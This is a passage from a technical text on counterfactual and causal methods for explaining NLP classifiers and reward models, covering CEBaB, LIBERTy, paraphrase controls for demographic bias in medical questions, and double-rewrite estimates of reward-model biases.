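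Joshi and He tested this with RoBERTa and training sets of 1,400 examples. After training on edits that only inserted words, the model got 79.3% of other insertions right but only 55.0% of edits that changed a negation. After training on ordinary SNLI examples, it got 74.9% and 69.3% right. They also trained models on all kinds of edits together and tested them on MNLI. BERT's accuracy was half a point higher than with ordinary training, but the stronger RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. Edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples.

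The edits also strengthened an existing bias by increasing the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation. Models trained on the edited data did worse on MNLI pairs in which a negation doesn't signal a contradiction, with 55.7% correct compared with 63.3%. Larger changes may avoid some of these problems. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite texts more freely, and in some settings this produced better sentiment classifiers than people's minimal edits did.

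### One aspect of a restaurant visit

Flipping a label may change many concepts at once. Measuring the effect of a single concept requires an edit that changes that concept and preserves the others. *CEBaB* starts with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Crowd workers rewrote each one as if one aspect of the visit had been different, which gave 15,089 texts in all. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or not mentioned. Five workers then labeled the aspects of every text and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the labels for the edited aspect matched what the editor had been asked to convey.

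One example in the paper is the four-star review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The rating drops to two stars if the lobster is changed to terrible, and rises to five if the waiter is changed to friendly instead. For this visit, the effect of making the food bad is therefore −2 stars, and that of making the service good is +1.

The same comparison for a model's output is the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. If a concept $C$ has the value $c$ in a text $x$, the effect of changing it to $c'$ is

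$$\text{ICaCE} = E[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\ U = u] - f(x)$$

where $f$ is the model and $u$ stands for the circumstances behind the text, in this case the visit and the customer. The formula contains an expectation because the same customer could describe the altered visit in more than one way. In practice, researchers usually have a single rewritten text $x'$ and compute $f(x') - f(x)$.

Suppose a classifier gives probabilities of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to one through five stars for the original review, and 0, 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.7 for a rewrite in which the waiter is friendly. The effect is (0, 0, −0.2, −0.3, +0.5), and the expected rating rises from 4.0 to 4.7.

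Averaging over many pairs of texts gives each aspect's average effect on the model's rating, which can be compared with its effect on people's ratings. The model is BERT, trained on original and edited reviews but never on two versions of the same review. Its rating is the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Effect on people's ratings, in stars | Effect on BERT's ratings, in stars |
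|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT's predictions change most with food and least with noise, as they should. They also seem to change too much with service and ambiance. This could happen if good service and good food tend to occur together in the training reviews, and the effect BERT learned for service includes some of the effect of food.

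However, the human figures for these two aspects may be too low for comparison. For any single visit, changing the service from negative to not mentioned and then to positive must have the same total effect as changing it directly from negative to positive. In people's ratings, the two steps average 0.91 and 0.53 stars. Their total of 1.44 is well above the 0.98 for the direct change and almost equal to BERT's 1.42. For ambiance, the two steps add up to 1.41. The averages can disagree because each comes from a different set of reviews, so the apparent overreaction may result from which reviews the workers edited in which way.

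The choice of editor also adds some noise. In 176 cases, two workers made the same change to the same review, and most of the resulting pairs differed by at most one star.

### Why a similar real review did so well

The main purpose of CEBaB is to test explanation methods. A method has to predict the effect of an edit on the model's output without seeing the edited text. The researchers compared predicted and actual effects in three ways: the distance between the two lists of differences, the mismatch in their direction, and the mismatch in their size. Zero is perfect on each measure. They also included a very simple baseline. It predicts the four aspects of a review, changes the one in question, finds a real review with the resulting combination, and runs the model on that review instead. For BERT with five ratings, the errors were:

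| Method | Distance | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real review with matching aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Observed difference | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

S-Learner is a small statistical model that learns to predict BERT's output from the four aspects. It had the smallest distance, and INLP was slightly ahead on direction, but both were much worse than the matched review on size. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than random guessing on direction.

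Using a matched review has three advantages. The estimate reflects the specific change, such as from complaint to praise, whereas CausaLM and INLP can estimate only the effect of removing a concept. Matching also keeps the other three aspects the same, much like the adjustment for festival week, while the observed difference leaves them confounded with the aspect that changed. Finally, the prediction comes from running the actual model on a real text, whereas CausaLM compares two models.

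The errors are still large. A matched review describes another visit by another customer, and BERT's output may depend on much more than the four aspects. The method also works partly because restaurant ratings depend heavily on a few aspects, which a classifier can recognize. It would be harder to find a match for a text with dozens of relevant concepts.

### Having a language model write the other version

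A language model can rewrite a review to change one concept, which avoids the need to search for a similar review. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT change one aspect of a CEBaB review while keeping the confounding aspects fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, on reviews paired with human edits. They used the rewritten texts to explain five classifiers, all released by 2023: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama-2.

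| Source of the comparison text | Mean error over the three measures |
|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 |
| Real review with matching aspects | 0.58 |
| Random review with the new value of the aspect | 0.66 |

The best matching method, which Gat and colleagues developed, uses ChatGPT's rewrites only for training. It learns a representation in which a review is close to its own rewrites and far from reviews in which the wrong aspect has changed. It then finds the closest real review. Using ten comparison texts instead of one reduced the error of every method, for example from 0.58 to 0.49 for matching on aspects and from 0.30 to 0.28 for ChatGPT with examples.

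Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, which they call order-faithfulness. An order-faithful explanation ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect, but it doesn't have to get the size of the effects right. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard on average, while explanations computed only from observed data can fail. To show how the latter fail, they add a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the observed data unchanged. The explanation stays the same too, so it must rank the effects wrongly either with the confounder or without it.

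The first part is less reassuring than it sounds because its proof assumes that the expected output for an approximate counterfactual equals the output under the intervention. A particular language model's rewrites may not satisfy this assumption, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### Total and direct effects

The edits in CEBaB change one aspect of a restaurant review and leave the others unchanged. In other domains, changing one concept would often change others too. LIBERTy, a set of tests that Toker and colleagues published in January 2026, includes these further changes because every text in it comes from a known causal model.

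In its job-application data, each text is a personal statement, and the label is the applicant's quality on a scale from 0 to 2. Race, age and gender influence education. Education and age influence socioeconomic status and work experience, and education also influences volunteering and certificates. The equations for education $E$ and quality $Q$ are

$$E = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big), \qquad Q = \text{round}\big(0.3\,(E + V + C + W) + \varepsilon_Q\big)$$

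where $R$, $A$ and $G$ are numerical codes for race, age group and gender, $V$ is volunteering, $C$ certificates, $W$ work experience, and each $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Values outside a scale move to its nearest end. Toker and colleagues took inspiration from US labor statistics, but the numbers are invented and make no claim about real applicants.

A woman ($G = 0$) with $R = 1$, $A = 1$ and $\varepsilon_E = 0.4$ has an education value of $0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 = 1.2$, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If $G$ were 1 and everything else about her were the same, the value would be 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Suppose that she has a work experience level of 1 and no certificates or volunteering, that the extra degree would not change these, and that $\varepsilon_Q = -0.2$. She then scores $0.3 \times 2 - 0.2 = 0.4$, which rounds to 0, "not recommended". As a man she would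 score 0.7, which rounds to 1, "potential hire".

This difference is part of the total effect of gender, which includes everything that follows from the change. The direct effect is the effect of gender when the concepts in between, called mediators, keep their old values. With education held at a bachelor's degree, the score stays at 0.4. Gender doesn't appear in the equation for quality, so its direct effect on quality is zero for every applicant. Its total effect on quality is 0.369, measured as the sum of absolute changes over the three labels.

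Education affects the quality score both directly and indirectly. If we ignore the rounding and the ends of the scales, one more level of education adds 0.3 to the score directly. It also raises work experience by 0.3, volunteering by 0.335 and certificates by 0.195, which together add another $0.3 \times 0.83 \approx 0.25$. Nearly half of education's total effect is therefore indirect. Gender affects the score only through education, and its total effect is 0.4 times education's, or about 0.22.

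A minimal edit of the woman's statement would change "woman" to "man" and keep the bachelor's degree, so it would measure the direct effect of gender on a classifier's output. LIBERTy's version would also change the degree to a master's, so it measures the total effect. An employer who wants to know whether a screening program penalizes women with the same qualifications as men needs the direct effect, because the total effect also includes inequality that arose before anyone applied.

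### How strongly models react to each concept

Toker and colleagues measured total effects on five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the artificial texts, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. All five date from 2024 or earlier. For the job applications, the average changes in output were:

| | Gender | Race | Age | Education | Work experience | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
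| True effect on quality | 0.369 | 0.636 | 0.913 | 1.357 | 0.866 | 0.599 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.432 | 0.715 | 0.613 | 1.297 | 0.285 | 0.732 |
| T5 | 0.398 | 0.742 | 0.513 | 1.143 | 0.168 | 0.443 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.503 | 0.799 | 0.756 | 0.425 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.283 | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.381 | 0.329 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.355 | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.227 |

Changing an applicant's gender shifts DeBERTa's predictions by close to the true total effect, but this doesn't show that the predictions depend on the right concepts. The statements mention both gender and education, so the classifier could be responding to either. A third version of each statement, with the new gender and the old education, would separate the effects of the two concepts.

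DeBERTa's predictions also change far too little when work experience changes. Experience and education are correlated in the training texts, so a classifier can predict quality fairly well from education alone. Changing each concept separately shows that DeBERTa does this. Toker and colleagues single out Qwen as the model that best reflects the true effects, which is correct for the nurse interviews about violence at work. For the job applications, DeBERTa comes closer on average over all eight concepts, and Qwen labels only 49% of the statements correctly.

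The results for other concepts weaken the suggestion that developers trained Llama and GPT-4o to react less to demographic ones. In the violence data, Llama is insensitive to all seven concepts. Its values lie between 0.208 and 0.227, even for the nurse's department, which has a true effect of 1.232.

GPT-4o is more selective. Its reaction to the department, at 1.203, is almost as strong as the true effect warrants. But its values are low for years in the job (0.256) and, among the applicants, for certificates and volunteering, which aren't demographic. Its strong reaction to race in the violence data doesn't fit the suggestion either.

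The texts also limit some of the numbers. When people checked the personal statements, they could find or infer only 85% of the intended concept values, compared with 98% in the interviews. A classifier can't respond to a value that is missing from the text, which can reduce the measured change. Each new version differs from the original in wording as well as in the concept, which can increase the measured change.

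### Two benchmarks with opposite results

LIBERTy tests explanation methods as CEBaB does, but uses texts from the causal model as the reference. Toker and colleagues used Gemini-1.5-Pro, a model from 2024, to write the edited versions. They report the mean error and an order-faithfulness score. For that score, they take two possible changes to the same text and check, for each label, whether the explanation correctly identifies which change raises the label's probability more.

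| Method | Mean error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts, exact values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general-purpose sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Versions written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Versions written by a language model had about half the error of matched reviews on CEBaB, but here they do worse than every matching method. Toker and colleagues could apply LEACE only to the disease data, where a symptom can be absent, and only to the three trained models, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. On the same data and models, the language model's versions have an average error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, so the two methods are closer than they appear in the table.

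Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people edit. When asked to change what a short review says about the service, a person and a language model will both replace a few words, so the model can predict the human version well without representing how the concept affects anything else. On this view, CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editing. Some of Gat and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their best method was a small model trained on the human edits. They also found similar patterns in a second dataset, about people's positions on topics such as abortion, but GPT-4 had written the reference versions there. One language model was therefore predicting another's edits.

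Overlooking the consequences of a change can't be the main problem with the versions that language models write. If it were, their versions should do best where a change has few consequences, as in LIBERTy's disease data. The texts are posts by patients, and the disease causes the symptoms. Of the seven symptoms, only sensitivity to light and nasal congestion influence another one, headache, so changing any of the other five has no further consequences. Yet the language model's versions did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the interviews and 0.52 for the job applications.

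An experiment with different prompts doesn't support that explanation either. Toker and colleagues tried four instructions on the job applications and chose the one that names the mediators and lets them change, which they described as the best. But in their results, an instruction called "Fix All" had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). It is hard to draw a conclusion from this because they describe "Fix All" as telling the model to keep every other concept the same, while the prompt they print tells it that some of them may need adjusting.

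Other differences between the two benchmarks could matter more. GPT-4o writes each of LIBERTy's reference versions from scratch instead of editing the original, so the wording changes throughout the text. This may shift a classifier's output in a way that a method that changes only a few words will miss. The matching methods also average over three texts, which had helped every method in the earlier study, while the language model apparently wrote only one version for each change.

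Order-faithfulness may put minimal edits at a further disadvantage. Random guessing should get about half of the comparisons right, but the language model's versions score only 0.10 when they are used to explain Llama on the disease data, plausibly because of ties. If neither of two edits changes Llama's output, the explanation ranks the two changes as equal, and under the paper's definition it gets no credit unless the true effects are also equal.

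The ranking of methods also varies with the model being explained. For GPT-4o on the job applications, the versions written by the language model had the lowest error, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the best matching method. In ranking the concepts in the violence data by their overall importance to GPT-4o, the two methods tied at 0.95. Matching's overall advantage comes largely from the models trained on LIBERTy's own texts, especially DeBERTa.

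A human-edited reference shows what a model does when a reader would notice one change and little else, while a reference generated from a causal model shows what it would have done if the person's circumstances had been different from the start. A writer couldn't produce the second kind from the text alone, because nobody can tell from a personal statement that being a man adds 0.4 to a person's education before rounding in this invented world. A method that searches among texts from that world can pick up such regularities without the equations, since men in its collection more often have higher degrees. Nobody has the equations for real applicants, so a researcher who wants the total effect has to assume a causal graph and defend it.

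## When an edit changes more than the concept

Changing a concept in a text requires changing some of the words. If the model's output then changes, the cause may be the concept or the new wording. This problem already arose with the template sentences for CausaLM, where replacing "Sara" with "Dan" might have affected a classifier simply because the name was different.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a question changes a model's answer, even when the patient's gender stays the same. They used 919 multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA, limited to diagnoses for which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions when they reworded one sentence in each and left the gender alone. When they instead swapped every gender word, it changed its answer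 to 14.9%. That is a difference of about 7 questions, though the 14.9% on its own could look like a gender bias.

### One treatment in several versions

Treatment variation irrelevance is the condition that every version of a treatment leads to the same outcome. The forum icons violated this condition because some were red and others blue, and the colour affected the number of likes.

A version of a treatment sometimes includes something extra. *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects in Indirect Comparisons with Limited Patient-Level Data* (2020) describes two trials of the same drug, and only one trial also gives patients counselling to help them keep taking it. Comparing the trials mixes the effects of the drug and the counselling, and adjusting for differences between the patients doesn't separate them. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because what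 the researchers assigned may not be precisely the treatment, as *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) points out.

Edited texts have the same problem, because a writer can make a patient female with "28F", "a young woman", "she" or a first name, and a model may react differently to each. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the concept with its wording. The effect of replacing "male" with "female" in a particular text is well defined, but the effect of "the patient's gender" is not when different wordings give different results.

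A researcher can respond by defining the intervention more narrowly, or by trying many wordings to see whether the result holds. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of rewording alone and test whether the edit has a larger effect.

### A paraphrase as the control

As a control, they have GPT-5.2 paraphrase each original text, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the edit did, to within half a percentage point. In one text, a 28-year-old woman asks about pain in her arms after sneezing. Swapping her gender changes one token out of 58. The matched paraphrase also changes one, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

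The matching is necessary because models react more to larger changes. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they changed 60%. An edit would therefore look less influential than it is when compared with a heavier paraphrase, and more influential when compared with a lighter one.

The share of changed answers, called the flip rate, misses much of what happens to the model's probabilities. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still yes and the flip rate stays the same. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a flip. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two lists of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M$:

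$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 to 1. With two possible answers, it is 0.021 when the probability of one falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.001 when it falls from 0.52 to 0.48, although only the second fall changes which answer is more likely.

For each text $i$, they subtract the divergence that the paraphrase causes from the divergence that the edit causes:

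$$\Delta_i = JSD(\text{original}_i, \text{edit}_i) - JSD(\text{original}_i, \text{paraphrase}_i)$$

A t-test then shows whether the average of these differences is reliably above zero. Pairing the two changes text by text helps because some questions are close calls, and a model will react strongly to any change in them.

On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average divergence was 0.101 with the gender swap and 0.096 with the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). A 70-billion-parameter model was steadier, changing 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. Its differences in answer changes (p = 0.038) and in divergence (p = 0.016) were both significant. So the larger model did react to gender, but much less than the 7.4% alone suggests.

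### Which effects exceed the control

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark whose creators had reported that patients' gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. It contains 100 patient texts, each with three yes/no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should see a doctor, and needs resources such as lab tests. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, or add either uncertain phrases like "I think" or colourful language such as exclamations.

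Four edits were each tested against the matched paraphrase on three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Five were significant after a correction for the number of tests. All five involved the colourful language edit and the smaller model, which changed its answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often after that edit than after the paraphrase.

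They also ran a weaker check. A model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt, so they compared each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged text. The table counts combinations of model and question, six for each edit:

| Edit | More change than repeated runs | More change than the paraphrase, on at least one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
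| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain phrases | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colourful language | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The two checks use different statistics, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who controlled only for randomness would have reported 14 effects, 12 of which are no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

A test that rejects nearly everything might be too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patients' gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than with the paraphrase. Making the patient a year older had a negligible effect on the answers to that question.

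The method also found a subtler effect where they expected one. Two Qwen3 models read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For this task the researchers used a signed measure. Let $d_i$ be $+1$ if the edit made the person female and $-1$ if it made the person male, and let $\Delta_i$ now be the log-odds of "professor" after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. They fitted

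$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and found a $\beta$ of about −0.5 for both models. Making a person female thus multiplies the odds of "professor" by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, which would take a biography from 50% to 38%. With 4,472 biographies, this was far too consistent to be chance. Yet for the larger model the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The log-odds in this task had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so few biographies were close enough to the boundary for a shift of 0.5 to matter.

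Using swaps in both directions also cancels any side effect that is the same both ways. Suppose swapping gender words adds $c$ to the log-odds whichever way the swap goes. The average change is then $\beta + c$ for people changed from male to female and $-\beta + c$ for people changed from female to male. Half the difference between these averages is $\beta$.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

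The first medical result, 14.9% against 14.1%, doesn't show that the smaller model is unaffected by gender. The p-value for that difference (0.272) implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true excess could be anywhere from zero to 3.4 points. That range includes the 1.4 points that were significant for the larger model. The MedPerturb tests had only 100 texts each, so they could miss even larger effects. Yang and colleagues say their null results mean only that an edit is indistinguishable from the control.

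Most of their tests also compare the sizes of score changes and ignore their direction, so an edit that always favours one group can look the same as a paraphrase that lowers as many scores as it raises.

This matters for their re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model recommends yes or no on an important decision about a person. In 70 scenarios, describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. None of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant against the paraphrase. But the researchers used only unsigned tests here, which ignore the direction of a change, because each comparison runs in one direction, from a white 60-year-old man to someone else. For a claim of discrimination, it would be more relevant to test whether the paraphrases also pushed the answers consistently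 towards "yes".

A one-sided test can also hide an effect. Yang and colleagues tested whether models refuse pain treatment to Black patients more often than to white patients. For GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the result was p = 0.999. In a one-sided test, a value this high means the model refused white patients more often, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.002. When the control was a fixed sentence added to the text rather than a paraphrase of it, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

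They also repeated an older analysis of the same questions, in which 5 of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender were significant. For 4 of the 5, a paraphrase also had a significant effect, which they take as a reason to doubt that race was responsible. I agree, but two changes can both have significant effects that differ in size, so the difference between the effects needs to be tested too.

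All these comparisons assume that the paraphrase preserves the text's meaning. This is plausible for small edits, even if "fairly intense" is perhaps slightly stronger than "somewhat intense", but much less plausible for large ones. The colourful version of the text about sneezing changed so much that GPT-5.2 could not produce a matching paraphrase in 50 attempts. The closest one describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said, and ends with a question about whether to treat it as urgent. A model that changes its advice after reading this may be responding sensibly to new information. Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a clinical text is certain to preserve its meaning. If the paraphrases do change the meaning, they raise the threshold that the edit's effect must exceed, and the comparison will miss real effects.

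A weaker control added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" instead. Colourful language produced 26 percentage points more flips than this control in the smaller model and 10 points more in the larger one. Much of that difference may come from the size of the edit, since the added sentence changes far fewer tokens. The matched paraphrases had the same problem to a lesser degree. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest all changed too little. The significant effects of colourful language may therefore be somewhat overestimated, but this problem gives less reason to doubt the null results for uncertain phrases. Swapping or removing gender had no significant effect against either control.

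### Rewriting a text twice

A paraphrase shows how much change to expect from wording alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) try to subtract that change from the estimate. They worry that a reward model trained to reward helpful answers may instead reward long ones. They prompt GPT-4o to change one attribute of an answer and nothing else, but it also corrects spelling, removes stray formatting and adopts a slightly formal tone, all of which can affect the score.

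Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose that an attribute adds 0.5 to the score and that any rewriting adds 0.3:

| Text | Attribute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | absent | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | present | 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | absent | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 |

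Comparing the original with the rewrite gives 0.8, which is too high. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.5, because both include the same 0.3.

If the original already has the attribute, it scores 1.5, the rewrite without the attribute scores 1.3, and the second rewrite scores 1.8. The single rewrite now gives an effect of 0.2, which is too low, and the double rewrite again gives 0.5. In a collection with equal numbers of both kinds of text, the single rewrite's errors would cancel in the average, but not if one kind is more common or if rewriting improves one kind more than the other.

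Reber and colleagues tested the second possibility by measuring how a reward model's scores for film reviews depend on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, so it wrongly attributes the 2-point difference to the opening vowel. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, both free of the added typos, and is zero. Over the whole set, both the observed difference and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the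 double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, again expecting almost none. They selected about 9,000 film reviews so that length and sentiment were unrelated, then introduced a correlation and strengthened it step by step until every long review was positive and every short one negative. As the correlation grew, the observed difference rose, as it had for the coloured bars, and the single-rewrite estimate gradually fell below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

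For actual reward models nobody knows the true effect. Reber and colleagues found that the observed difference gives much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Some of the examples they print, chosen at random, show how this happens. The scores come from the reward model ArmoRM and lie between about 0.04 and 0.17:

| Averages over eight texts each | Observed difference | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
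|---|---|---|---|
| Length, answers to questions | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Positive sentiment, film reviews | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Eight texts are far too few to estimate an effect, but the pattern matches the full results. In the first row, the four short answers scored 0.109 on average. Making them longer raised the average to 0.138, and making them short again lowered it only to 0.134, so most of the gain did not come from length. Both rewrites also corrected the opening of one answer from "Pros for ssd's" to "Pros for SSDs".

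The choice of method can change the conclusion about a product. NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases of an earlier one, including a preference for length. When measured with the double rewrite, the reduction in length bias was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same procedure to make the pairs of answers they showed to reward models and human raters. The models preferred the more verbose answer in 60.1% of pairs and the list-formatted answer in 89.5%. These percentages measure how often the attribute affects the choice, but not how much it changes the score.

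### When the side effects don't cancel

The double rewrite depends on two assumptions. Write $W$ for the attribute, $Z$ for features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for incidental ones that it may change, such as punctuation. The score must be a sum of separate parts,

$$R = R_{W,Z}(W, Z) + R_\xi(\xi),$$

and each rewrite must draw its incidental features from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute. The average of $R_\xi$ is then the same in both rewrites and disappears from the difference.

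Suppose instead that rewriting adds 0.3 to the score when it adds the attribute but only 0.1 when it removes it. The two rewrites then score 1.8 and 1.1, and the estimate is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Some evidence suggests that the direction matters. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models graded direct rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added an attribute received about 9.4 from both, while those that removed one received 8.0 and 8.4. A more elaborate rewriting procedure scored above 9 in both directions. This evidence is weak because the grades measure the quality of the rewrites, not their side effects on a reward.

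The failure is clearer when the first rewrite destroys information. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety scored 0.164. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking," which scored 0.047. Asked to make that more helpful, GPT-4o had too little information and requested more details, a response that scored 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.117 with the single rewrite and −0.007 with the double rewrite. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth here, because the second rewrite did not restore the helpfulness.

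Some attributes don't apply to every text. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. This question has no sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples to look for such cases and use only datasets where the attribute applies to every text. They acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

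The instruction to the rewriter also helps define the attribute. "More helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" will produce different texts and possibly different effects. Reber and colleagues regard this ambiguity as unavoidable and recommend refining the instruction until the rewrites look right.

Comparing the original with the second rewrite is a partial check for side effects of rewriting, since the two should have the same attribute and differ only in changes that rewriting introduced. For the four short answers, that difference was 0.025, about six times the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of their length (0.004). But this check can't detect a side effect that appears when the attribute is added and disappears when it is removed. To illustrate verbosity, Bharadwaj and colleagues print a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise next to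 a longer version, which recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A second rewrite that shortens the answer may well remove those details. The double-rewrite estimate would then include their effect in the effect of length, although a reader might prefer the longer answer because it says more.
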